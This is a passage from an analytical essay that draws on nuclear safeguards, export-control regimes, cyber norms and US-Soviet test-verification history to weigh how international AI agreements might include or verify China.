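The treaty allows the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. All other members must let the agency apply safeguards to all their nuclear material. By May 2023 the agency had concluded comprehensive safeguards agreements with 182 states, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. The five weapon states have only "voluntary offer" agreements, under which a government offers certain facilities and the agency chooses which of them to inspect.

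The offers began as a response to commercial concerns. In 1967, during negotiations over the treaty, Japan and several Western European countries objected that inspections would slow down their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets while American companies escaped both. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, President Johnson broke the deadlock that December by promising to let the agency into all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later, and the two promises helped persuade West Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

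Inspecting every American and British site on offer would have required doubling the agency's safeguards budget, so it inspects only a sample. The first American list, in 1980, had more than 200 facilities, and the agency initially chose three for full inspections. Since then, its inspectors have visited only twelve of the sites licensed by the NRC, the American civilian nuclear regulator.

The other nuclear-weapon states have allowed no more inspection. Hiroshima for Peace, a website that tracks nuclear policy, lists ten facilities under safeguards in 2022 across all five states. Russia and the United States had one each, both storage sites. India, which has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had sixteen at about the same time.

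Weapon states can also withdraw sites and material from inspection. The United States may take a facility off its list if it becomes important to national security, and may move nuclear material from a listed site to one that inspectors can't enter. The agency's annual finding for 2024 was that material at the selected sites in the five countries had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards", as the agreements permit.

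So American officials and their Soviet and Chinese counterparts learned almost nothing about each other's compliance from the IAEA. There was little to verify, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty put no limit on how much bomb material the five recognized nuclear-weapon states could make. Washington and Moscow checked each other's weapons through satellites and separate bilateral agreements.

The exemption for nuclear-weapon states is a bigger problem for an "IAEA for AI" than the three criticisms Belfield answers: that governments don't agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. According to UN figures that Tanner and colleagues cite, the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. An agency with the same exemption would inspect everyone except these two countries, where most frontier training happens.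 To be useful, it would have to place the same demands on them that the IAEA places on Germany and Japan.

The voluntary offers show that a powerful state can win over its allies by accepting some of the burden itself. An American offer to admit inspectors to a few data centres might therefore bring in countries such as France or South Korea, even if China refused. The offers also show that inspectors can work near secrets. Between 1983 and 1985, inspectors made occasional unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of an American uranium enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. The American agreement also lets them study especially sensitive designs on American premises, so the government doesn't have to send the designs to the agency.

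### What brought China in

After its first nuclear test in 1964, China dismissed the treaty that banned most nuclear tests as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It later called the NPT discriminatory, although the treaty allowed China and four other countries to keep their nuclear weapons. It also sold nuclear goods to countries that had not accepted IAEA safeguards. Yet it joined the IAEA in 1984, the NPT in 1992 and the NSG in 2004.

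Pan, writing in *The Foreign Service Journal*, a magazine for American diplomats, gives much of the credit to American inducements. In 1981 the United States began helping China build a civilian nuclear safety regulator almost from nothing, and opened talks on a nuclear trade agreement. To meet the American conditions, China committed to non-proliferation in principle and joined the IAEA. American specialists then began teaching Chinese officials how to guard and account for nuclear material. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at American laboratories and the American nuclear regulator, and they took American methods home to senior posts.

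The United States pressured China as well as helping it. In 1996 Washington learned that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan ring magnets, parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. It told Beijing that American companies could not sell China nuclear technology until China strengthened its export controls. American experts then advised on the new regulations and trained the people who would enforce them. The trade agreement took effect in 1998, but American officials continued to tie its benefits to China's conduct and to membership of the NSG. China was planning to spend up to $35 billion on 30 reactors, so both sides had money at stake. Two years after China joined, Washington approved Westinghouse's sale of reactors and the technology behind them.

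Pan wants nuclear cooperation with China to resume, and probably gives American diplomacy too much credit. France joined the NPT in the same year as China, and it didn't need American help to build a nuclear industry. The end of the Cold War and the discoveries in Iraq may have led both governments to join. American offers explain details such as the timing of China's export controls better than they explain why China came to support nonproliferation.

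Even so, this is the best precedent for the separate channel that Sheehan and Singer propose. American technical help came years before China joined any supplier group, and China got more trade as it accepted more rules. But Washington openly used trade as a reward for better conduct, while Sheehan and Singer both reject trading chips for safety cooperation. The United States also cut back that reward in 2018, when it severely restricted nuclear exports to China, citing theft and possible military use. China stayed in the NSG, but Chinese officials weighing an offer of chips now have reason to doubt that it would last.

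### What China did with its seat

Before China joined the NSG, Henry Hyde, who chaired the House International Relations Committee, asked whether China would obstruct the group as Russia sometimes had. The State Department's John Wolf replied that officials did "not foresee China posing the same difficulties". Zaborsky's 2004 article *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* reported that others in the Bush administration privately opposed China's entry.

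The doubters turned out to be right about Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and has never signed the NPT. The 1992 rule therefore barred NSG members from selling it reactors. Before joining the group, China had agreed to supply two at a site called Chashma. In 2004, Chinese officials said they did not intend to sell any more, according to people who were present and spoke to Hibbs (2011) for *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*.

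In March 2010 Hibbs, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, visited an industry exhibition in Beijing, where a display panel listed two more reactors for Chashma among a Chinese company's projects. Until then, the only evidence of these reactors had been rumours and remarks by Pakistani officials. When several governments asked for an explanation at the NSG's meeting that June, the Chinese delegation gave vague assurances that all of China's exports would follow the guidelines. The group had no inspectors and no procedure for settling the question.

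China argues that its 1986 agreement with Pakistan covers the later sales. According to the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a Pakistani research institute, the agreement had no end date and did not limit the number of reactors. The United States rejected the argument, and China never produced an earlier contract for the new reactors. Other members eventually stopped pressing the matter.

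China is building a fifth reactor at Chashma for about $4.8 billion, largely on Chinese credit, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*. Dawn's *IAEA's board of governors unanimously approves safeguards for Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026) reports that the board's vote took place on March 4, 2026. Inspectors will therefore be able to check that fuel from this reactor does not go into bombs, even though most of China's partners in the NSG think such sales break the rules.

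Russia broke the group's rules before China did. It sold reactors to India, which also stood outside the NPT, citing a 1988 agreement. It then supplied fuel for an Indian power plant under an exception meant for safety emergencies, and nearly all the other members objected. The United States went further in 2008, when it pressed the group into exempting India from the 1992 rule altogether, partly because it wanted India as a counterweight to China. Pakistani officials had already said that China would wait for the American deal with India before announcing its own new sales.

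As in CoCom, a country got better terms than its record would have earned because it was useful against a rival. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that the rules on AI chips would be relaxed for America's friends in the same way.

India has sought a seat in the NSG since 2011. Every existing member must agree, and in 2016 the United States lobbied hard for India before President Obama left office. By the end of that year, nearly every country with doubts may have been ready to give way, but China was not. Beijing says India must first join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, which India refuses to do. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had also criticised the push to admit a country outside the treaty, so China's objection has some basis in principle. But China's sales to Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, make it hard to believe that China is acting on that principle.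 Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador to the IAEA, got India to agree in principle not to block Pakistan later, but China did not change its mind. The members again failed to reach consensus in 2025, according to Hiroshima Prefecture (2026).

### The missile group that kept China out

The MTCR began much more like CoCom. Seven countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan) founded it in April 1987 after four years of negotiation. They wanted to keep missile technology from the Communist bloc and from countries with nuclear weapons programmes, and Zaborsky writes that they saw China as a particular threat. Members restrict exports of missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. Each government decides on its own exports, but all members must agree to admit a new one.

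Russia joined the missile group in 1995, the same year the Wassenaar group admitted it. It was soon accused of breaking the rules in its exports to India and Iran, but again it remained a member.

China's case was harder because by the early 1990s it was both a target of the controls and an exporter, selling missiles or parts to Pakistan, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria. The United States tried to stop these sales with sanctions, which it had imposed on China ten times by 2004, and with an offer of space business. A January 1995 agreement allowed China to launch 15 American-built satellites into high orbit by the end of 2001. In November 2000 Beijing promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, as defined by the MTCR's payload and range threshold. The State Department then agreed to discuss extending the launch deal.

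Neither side followed through quickly. China had also promised a list of goods that would need an export licence, but did not publish it until August 2002. By then the United States had imposed new sanctions over missile sales, in September 2001, and dropped the talks on satellites.

The satellite launches had also shown that a reward for cooperation can help a military programme. In the 1990s, after three Chinese rockets failed and destroyed satellites made by Hughes and Loral, the two companies gave China rocket design information without the licences they needed. The Cox report, the result of a congressional inquiry, concluded in 1999 that this help had improved China's ballistic missiles. An agreement that gave China chips in return for accepting inspections would carry the same risk, since the chips that run a safety test can also train a military model.

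China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2004. The 34 members met in Seoul that October and could not agree to admit it. *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (Arms Control Today, 2004) quotes an American official as saying, "They're not there yet." A few weeks earlier, Washington had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies, one of them for spreading missile technology. Ten other applicants, including Romania and Slovenia, also failed, so the members were not singling China out. At their next annual meeting, they avoided the question.

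### What rules without a seat achieved

China still promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines from outside, which makes it the most important test of adherence on record. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, last reviewed in 2021, finds that China no longer sells complete missile systems and has tightened its export controls. That is a real change from its earlier sales. But members turned down its bid to join because Chinese companies were still supplying sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea.

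That pattern fits the incentives. A finished missile is large and hard to hide from satellites, and any sale implicates the government. Parts and machine tools are easy to disguise, and small companies can sell them without Beijing noticing or wanting to notice. Most of the firms involved did no business with the United States, so American sanctions had little effect on them. Similarly, Chinese officials might keep a promise to publish safety tests for a famous model more reliably than a promise to police what hundreds of smaller companies do with it.

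China's promise was also weaker than full adherence. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* describes a formal procedure in which an outsider commits to the group's rules, including any later changes, and the group then recognises it publicly. Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan have done this. Other countries, such as Israel, gave a pledge directly to Washington, which exempts them from certain American sanctions. China has neither kind of recognition. It would be odd for Beijing to bind itself to future rules that seven Western countries and their partners write without it, and Chinese officials would feel the same about guidance from the AI safety network.

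Zaborsky argued in 2004 that China should be let into the missile group, because leaving it out would encourage it to go on selling missile technology. After its rejection, China did not go back to selling complete missiles. As a member of the NSG, however, it sold reactors that most members thought were forbidden. Membership did not make China much more careful about the rules than adherence from outside did.

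Zaborsky also warned that a seat might bring China less than it hoped. Brazil joined the MTCR expecting help with its rockets, but the United States pressed it to scale back its launch programme. In 1998 the State Department halted a satellite-launching venture for a couple of months and fined Boeing $10 million because Boeing had shared technology with its Russian and Ukrainian partners, whose governments were members by then. Amodei's coalition promises its members free trade in chips, but joining the MTCR did not guarantee newer members the founders' trust.

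Keeping China out of the MTCR did hurt India. By 2015, Beijing refused to support India's entry to the NSG as long as Washington opposed China's entry to the MTCR. China had no vote in the MTCR and could not block India, which joined in June 2016 after Italy had blocked it the year before. India is still outside the NSG, where China has a vote. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still listed China's application as under review in April 2026, more than 21 years after the meeting in Seoul.

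## Whether rules written without a rival spread to it: cyber norms

China promised to follow the missile group's guidelines when it wanted to join the group and win American satellite contracts. Cyber rules came with fewer rewards, so they are a better test of whether a rival will adopt rules others wrote. Between 2001 and 2015, governments made cyber rules in three ways. European states and a few partners wrote a treaty on cybercrime. UN expert groups that included Russians and Chinese agreed on how states should behave online. The United States threatened sanctions and then got China to promise to end commercial hacking.

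### A treaty Russia helped to draft

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Countries that join must outlaw a common list of acts, such as breaking into a computer, and help one another's police collect electronic evidence. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025) lists the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa as the non-members that negotiated it with the Council's members. China and India did not take part in the negotiations.

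Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until March 2022, and Russian officials worked on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime from 1997 to 2001. Yet Russia was the only member that never signed it, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza.

Russia's stated reason was Article 32, which lets police in one member country collect certain data stored in another without asking that country's government. Eurojust's *Trans-Border Access to Stored Computer Data under Article 32* (2022) calls it one of the convention's most important provisions. For example, if a German detective is investigating a fraud and the victim's emails are on a server in Spain, the detective can read them without approaching the Spanish authorities if the victim agrees to share the mailbox. The Russian official Andrey Krutskikh and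 a co-author argued in 2014 that such cross-border investigations violate state sovereignty, as OCCRP's *Critics Say Russia Wants UN Cyber Treaty to Harm Rights, Protect Criminals* reports.

Alexander Seger, former executive secretary of the Council's committee on the convention, doubts that this was the real reason. He notes in a 2025 article for Just Security that the G8 countries, which then included Russia, had agreed to the same provision at a meeting in Moscow in October 1999. He thinks Russia disliked the treaty because its members rejected Russia's view that governments should control the information their citizens see, and because Russia had little interest in catching cybercriminals. Seger is defending a treaty he helped to run, but his evidence from the Moscow meeting is hard to dismiss.

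The same objection is more persuasive coming from India. EU Cyber Direct, a European research project, finds that India has brought its own law largely into line with the convention but has refused to join, partly because of Article 32 and partly because it had no part in drafting the text. The convention's list of crimes therefore spread to India, but its provision for accessing data abroad did not.

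Russia's refusal also counts against the idea that states accept intrusive rules more readily when they help write them. Russian officials had four years to argue for weakening or dropping Article 32, and their government still did not join.

### The treaty Russia asked for

Russia then spent years promoting a replacement. It lobbied unsuccessfully for a UN treaty at a crime congress in Brazil in 2010 and circulated its own draft in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, with the United States and Europe opposed.

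The Russian draft would have covered far more than hacking. According to Meduza, negotiators later struck out offences including incitement to subversion, extremism, and using digital information to mislead people. Western governments chose to take part in the talks rather than boycott them, and most of Russia's proposals failed. At the last session, in August 2024, Iran forced seven votes, with Russian support, on removing human rights safeguards. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report that only about twenty countries backed Iran each time. The General Assembly adopted the final text by consensus that December.

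According to Seger, the core of the UN treaty is copied from the Budapest Convention. Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart agree in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (2026) that it largely follows the older text. These sources are Western and describe a Western success, and Painter was once the State Department's top cyber diplomat, but Meduza's comparison of the drafts supports them. China signed the treaty in Hanoi on October 25, 2025, the first day it could. Rules that China had no part in writing thus reached it 24 years after the Budapest Convention, through a treaty that Russia had demanded as a replacement for that convention.

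The negotiators left out the provisions Russia most disliked, including Article 32. They also left out newer Budapest tools for getting electronic evidence across borders, and they added an article denying any country the right to exercise police powers on another's territory. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to verify an AI agreement, because China and Russia accepted a shared list of crimes but not a foreign official's right to reach evidence without their permission.

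| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted by | Council of Europe members, including Russia, and four others | All UN members |
| Opened for signature | November 2001 | October 2025 |
| Who can join | Outsiders need the consent of every party | Any UN member |
| Access to data abroad without the host government | Yes, with the consent of someone entitled to share it | No |
| Parties in 2026 | 82 | 3, with 40 needed |
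| Russia and China | Neither has joined | Both have signed, neither has ratified |

By mid-November 2026, 96 parties had signed the UN convention, but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported in *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026). Pavlova and colleagues wrote in May that momentum was slowing, and named six large economies that had not signed. Four of them, Germany, Canada, India and Indonesia, have since signed, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank. The United States is not listed there, which matters a great deal because American companies hold much of the evidence that foreign police want.

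The treaty's closest thing to an outside check is its dispute clause. If negotiation fails, one country can take another to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, as Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* explains. All three countries that have ratified the treaty have opted out of that clause.

Russia is not satisfied either and plans to attach reservations when it ratifies. Governments will meet in Vienna in January 2027 to start negotiating an additional protocol, and Russian officials want to add extremism, organising mass unrest, the "rehabilitation of Nazism" and the unlawful use of AI to the list of crimes.

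### Did exclusion cause the competing treaty?

The order of events suggests that Russia wanted different rules from the beginning. It first proposed a UN agreement on what it calls "international information security" in 1998. In September 2000, President Putin signed a doctrine that treated unwelcome information as a threat to the state. In June 2001, five months before the Budapest Convention opened for signature, Russia and eleven other former Soviet states signed their own agreement on computer crime. Russian officials were still taking part in the talks in Strasbourg, so Russia had not been shut out.

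But Russia could not have created a UN treaty alone. It needed a majority in the General Assembly, and it won one partly because some countries had been left out of the Budapest Convention. According to an Australian analysis cited by Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, some developing countries saw the convention as a European text, and some former colonies thought it showed too little regard for their sovereignty. India, which had complained of being left out, voted with Russia.

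In 2019, 79 countries supported negotiating a UN cybercrime treaty. In 2024, only about twenty supported removing its human rights safeguards. The comparison is rough, because the votes were on different questions and some governments mainly hoped for help fighting cybercrime. Still, it suggests that most of Russia's supporters wanted a universal treaty but not Russia's version.

If AI follows the same pattern, the safety network's membership will have little effect on what Beijing wants, but it could greatly affect how many other governments turn up when Beijing proposes something, as they did for its World AI Cooperation Organisation.

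The growth of the original treaty gives some support to the case for starting with a small group. More than ten countries joined the Budapest Convention during the UN talks. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June, with 13 more countries invited to join. Pavlova and colleagues explain that before 2022, joining had looked like siding with the West against a UN treaty. Once the UN talks had started, governments could join for practical reasons. The members also had a finished, tested text to bring to the negotiations, while few governments liked Russia's draft.

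### Eleven norms and no inspectors

The cybercrime treaties deal with criminals, while the main forum for the conduct of governments has been the UN, where Russia and China have had seats throughout. The UN forum is the closest thing in this field to Ryan's plan of including rivals from the start.

Russia wanted a binding treaty. Western governments objected that the same software can be used for attack and defence, that technology moves faster than treaties, and that Russia and China would not comply. Dodge and Hochberg now make much the same arguments about AI. The first UN group of government experts ended in deadlock in 2005. Pavlova and colleagues write that in the next group, the United States tried to head off a treaty by joining Russia in proposing voluntary norms.

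This worked for a while. An expert group agreed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 another, with American, Russian and Chinese members, agreed on eleven norms of responsible behaviour. Under these norms, for instance, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers operate from their territory. The groups worked by consensus, and the norms included no way to check compliance. The United States had preferred voluntary rules, so the lack of verification was not simply a concession to its rivals.

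On December 23, 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the 2015 report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017. Russia denies responsibility. Other governments could cite the norms as a shared standard when they condemned the attacks, but there is little sign that the norms restrained anyone.

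The consensus broke down in 2017, just before NotPetya, when that year's expert group disbanded without a report. Its members could not agree on how international law applies, particularly on whether a state could claim self-defence against a cyberattack. Cuba's expert objected publicly, and Russia and China reportedly took the same side. In 2018 the General Assembly approved two rival processes: a Russian-sponsored working group open to all UN members, and another expert group, sponsored by the United States. Many governments voted for both. The two groups reached compatible conclusions in 2021, and both reaffirmed the norms.

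A second open working group ran until July 2025, when its members agreed by consensus to replace the temporary groups with a permanent one, the Global Mechanism. According to Pavlova and colleagues, China had insisted on removing a paragraph from the final report that would have made states responsible for hackers acting as their proxies. That paragraph was the most likely to embarrass a government that uses contractors for hacking. The Global Mechanism has no more power to check compliance than its predecessors had.

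Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that the new body's first meeting, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead its two working groups. The chair then chose the leaders herself, and delegations were still arguing about her decision at the first full session in July. The Russian delegation again pressed for legally binding agreements there, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account.

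Governments adopted the agendas for 2026 and 2027 by consensus, and the working groups are due to meet for the first time on December 7. But EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that governments had also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. Any one government could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of those blocked were the researchers and network operators who know most about attacks. An AI body with the same rule could lose the outside evaluators that Amodei's plan relies on.

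Including Russia and China prevented a split in the rules. Both still formally accept the eleven norms, and no rival list exists. But inclusion did not produce compliance, and after more than twenty years of talks nobody has proposed a method of verification that all sides would accept.

### A promise under threat of sanctions

The United States tried a different approach with China in 2015. For years Chinese hackers had been stealing designs and business plans from American companies. Washington accepted that governments spy on each other, but objected to theft on behalf of Chinese firms. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking companies. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers, and that summer officials began preparing sanctions aimed at China.

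On September 25, 2015, during a visit to Washington, Xi Jinping joined Obama in pledging that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The two governments also promised regular ministerial talks, but neither agreed to any inspection. In November, the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, endorsed a similar commitment.

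Private companies could do some checking, because they were investigating the break-ins. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security firm FireEye, reviews 72 groups that the firm believed were based in China or working for its government. It counts 262 compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, from early 2013 to mid-2016, with 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The firm drew on its own investigations, the networks it monitored for clients and data from its security products. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly count fell by over 90%, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

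The monthly numbers must count each compromise in every month that it remained active, because five months at 60 would already exceed the total of 262. The fall could therefore partly reflect companies removing intruders sooner. Victims also often took months to discover a break-in, so a count published in June 2016 would have missed some that began that spring. FireEye's clients were not a random sample either. Still, a decline this steep is probably real, and American officials and security executives at the time thought China was broadly keeping its word, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016).

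The cause of the drop is less clear. Most of it came before the pledge, and FireEye dates its start to mid-2014, more than a year earlier. That is soon after the indictments, and John Carlin, the prosecutor who oversaw them, gave them much of the credit. But Xi was also reorganising the army, centralising its hacking units and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. In *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, Goldsmith (2016) thinks these reforms mattered most. Goldsmith argues that American sanctions never did China much harm, but that public accusations may have shown Xi what his own officers were doing. The decline also extended to countries that had indicted nobody, which fits Goldsmith's explanation better than Carlin's.

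The promise did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was violating it. The next month American prosecutors charged two men working with China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, with stealing from companies around the world by breaking into the contractors that managed the companies' computers. According to the indictment, that campaign began around 2014. Some of the theft had evidently continued throughout, carried out by people outside the army and in places FireEye's count may have missed. By 2018 the two countries were also in a trade war, so China had less to lose by ignoring the pledge.

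This is the most encouraging of the cyber cases, because a rival changed its behaviour for a time while the United States was increasing pressure on it. McGuire could fairly cite it to support negotiating from strength, but it would be a poor model for checking limits on AI training. American investigators could collect evidence of Chinese hacking from the networks of American victims, whereas the evidence of a forbidden training run would be in a Chinese data centre, which the United States could not inspect without permission.

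### The ransomware coalition

In October 2021 the White House brought together about thirty governments to fight ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The group, the Counter Ransomware Initiative, has since added many more countries. Members share information about attacks and discourage paying ransoms. India belongs to it, although it never joined the Budapest Convention. Russia and China are not members, and many of the worst gangs operate from Russia.

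The United States dealt with Moscow outside the coalition. Biden and Putin had agreed in June 2021 to hold expert talks on cybercrime, and American officials said they would raise the Russian gangs there. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 suspected members of the REvil gang and said it had acted at Washington's request. It was a rare case of Russia taking visible action against hackers who attacked foreigners, and the coalition had not prevented it.

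Almost six weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine. In April 2022 a Russian official said the United States had closed the channel. Russian courts later convicted several of the arrested men of payment-card offences, and the United States never got to question or try them. The coalition kept meeting but had no Russian counterpart to send its findings to.

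## Whether verification can run beside an embargo: American nuclear work with the Soviet Union and China

On August 17, 1988, Soviet scientists in Nevada measured the force of an American nuclear explosion with their own instruments. Six days later, President Reagan signed a trade law that banned imports from Toshiba Machine, the company that had sold Moscow milling machines for submarine propellers. CoCom's embargo on the Soviet Union was still in force, but it did not keep either government away from the other's test site. Advocates of a separate safety channel with China want much the same arrangement, with the channel operating while chip controls stay in force.

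### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

Treaties that the Soviet Union signed with President Nixon in 1974 and President Ford in 1976 limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate had approved neither treaty, but both governments said they would respect the limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding it. The negotiators had left verification to seismology, and *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, explains that distant seismic stations could not estimate yields accurately enough to settle whether Moscow was complying.

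Many seismologists thought the accusation rested on a misjudgment of how rock affects seismic waves. Waves lose less energy in the old, cold rock under the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, than in the hotter rock under Nevada, so the same bomb registers about 0.35 of a magnitude higher at Semipalatinsk. Magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so applying the Nevada scale without a correction would overestimate the yield of a Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three. A legal 115-kiloton test would look like one of about 340 kilotons. American officials did apply a correction, but their critics thought it was too small.

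In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site and three around the Nevada test site. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing the previous August and wanted to show that a complete ban could be checked. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban and took no part in the project.

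American officials still had some power over the project, because the stations used digital recording equipment of the kind that CoCom tried to keep from Moscow, and the scientists needed American export licences for it. The delay was short, and the first station was recording about six weeks after the agreement. But the case shows how an embargo can get in the way of verification. If American inspectors wanted to install controlled monitoring hardware in a Chinese data centre, they would need permission from the Commerce Department as well as from Beijing.

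The stations recorded earthquakes and a few chemical explosions that Soviet engineers set off for the scientists, but they did not check compliance with any agreement. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it had the Americans switch off their instruments during each test. The recordings showed how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which helped the scientists judge how large the disputed correction should be. The work also got Soviet officials used to having American instruments in Kazakhstan.

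### Measuring each other's bombs

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which estimates a bomb's yield from the shock wave close to it. Engineers lower a cable into the ground near the device. The explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electronics at the surface track how quickly it shortens. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods*, a technical review by the physicist Lamb, explains that the shock wave from a larger explosion starts out faster. Distances scale with the cube root of the yield, so in the same rock, a bomb eight times as powerful produces a given shock speed at twice the distance.

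American officials thought CORRTEX was accurate to within about 30%, while distant seismic stations could be wrong by a factor of two. On those figures, a 150-kiloton test might be measured at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons by seismology, but only from about 115 to 195 with the CORRTEX cable. But CORRTEX is more intrusive, as Lamb notes. The measuring team has to be at the site before the explosion, and a cable so close to a bomb could pick up signals that reveal something about its design.

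Moscow preferred seismology. Talks began in Geneva in November 1987, and the two governments soon agreed to try both methods on real explosions. They signed the detailed plan for this Joint Verification Experiment at the Moscow summit in May 1988. Each country would explode one device of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own site. Teams from both countries would measure it with cables in the ground, and seismic stations would record it from farther away. The United States exploded its device on August 17, and the Soviet Union exploded its device at Semipalatinsk on September 14.

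Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used seismic magnitudes to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons. The American and Soviet cable readings were about 115 and 122 kilotons. The three figures were within about 8% of each other and well under the limit. This supported the seismologists who had said their methods were good enough once they knew the rock at the test site. The on-site measurement also let American officials recheck their estimates of earlier Soviet tests.

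The experiment led to a new verification protocol, which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in June 1990. A country planning a test above 35 kilotons had to let the other side's inspectors examine the rock. For tests above 50 kilotons, it also had to let them take cable readings and record the explosion at seismic stations on its territory. To protect secrets, the visiting team had to bring two identical sets of equipment. The host picked one set for the measurement and could examine the other for hidden sensors. The Senate then approved both treaties unanimously, 16 years after Nixon had signed the first.

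The protocol took effect on December 11, 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so American teams never used the protocol to measure a Soviet bomb. The 1988 experiment was the only on-site American measurement of a Soviet test.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with having "facilitated progress on arms control agreements" and offers it as a precedent for working with China on AI. The experiment deserves that credit, because two governments that distrusted each other tested a method together, found that it worked, and wrote it into a treaty. An embargo was in force throughout, and the Soviet Union agreed without any offer to lift it. But the limit being verified was already 14 years old, and both sides said they were complying with it.

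### Locks for a rival's weapons

Other safety work besides verification also crossed the embargo. In the early 1960s American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, switches that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. President Kennedy's officials thought that Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons had similar locks. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, and Americans discussed them with Soviet scientists at unofficial meetings. The Americans shared the idea, and Soviet engineers could use it to build their own locks.

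In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from this and three later cases that the complexity of a safety technology largely decides whether a state can pass it to a rival. A state can share a simple device by describing it, but sharing a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work side by side, because much of the knowledge is in their heads and the device has to fit the recipient's weapons. Each side then risks revealing its designs, so it will cooperate only if its scientists already know and trust the other side's.

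In the 1990s American and Russian laboratories, building on contacts from the Joint Verification Experiment, worked together on much harder problems than locks, including the safety of warheads in storage and transport. China and Pakistan also wanted help making their weapons safer, but Washington refused to share its locks with either. By then the locks were far more complicated, and neither country's weapons scientists had ties with the Americans as close as the Russians did.

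The history of the Chinese request raises one objection. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, reports in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China asked for the locks in the early 1980s. Harold Agnew, an earlier director of the laboratory, brought the request home from a visit to China. Energy Department officials turned it down on the grounds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted. The legal grounds were also doubtful, since the treaty's ban on helping others make weapons covers help to Pakistan but not to China.

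Ding could fairly reply that China already had the idea, since McNaughton's speech had been public for almost twenty years, and so must have wanted the engineering, which was the part that needed trust. But the theory is still hard to test. There are only four cases, and the same country shared the technology in all of them. Relations with Russia in the 1990s were also better than relations with China in almost every respect, so good political relations might explain the sharing just as well as trust between scientists does.

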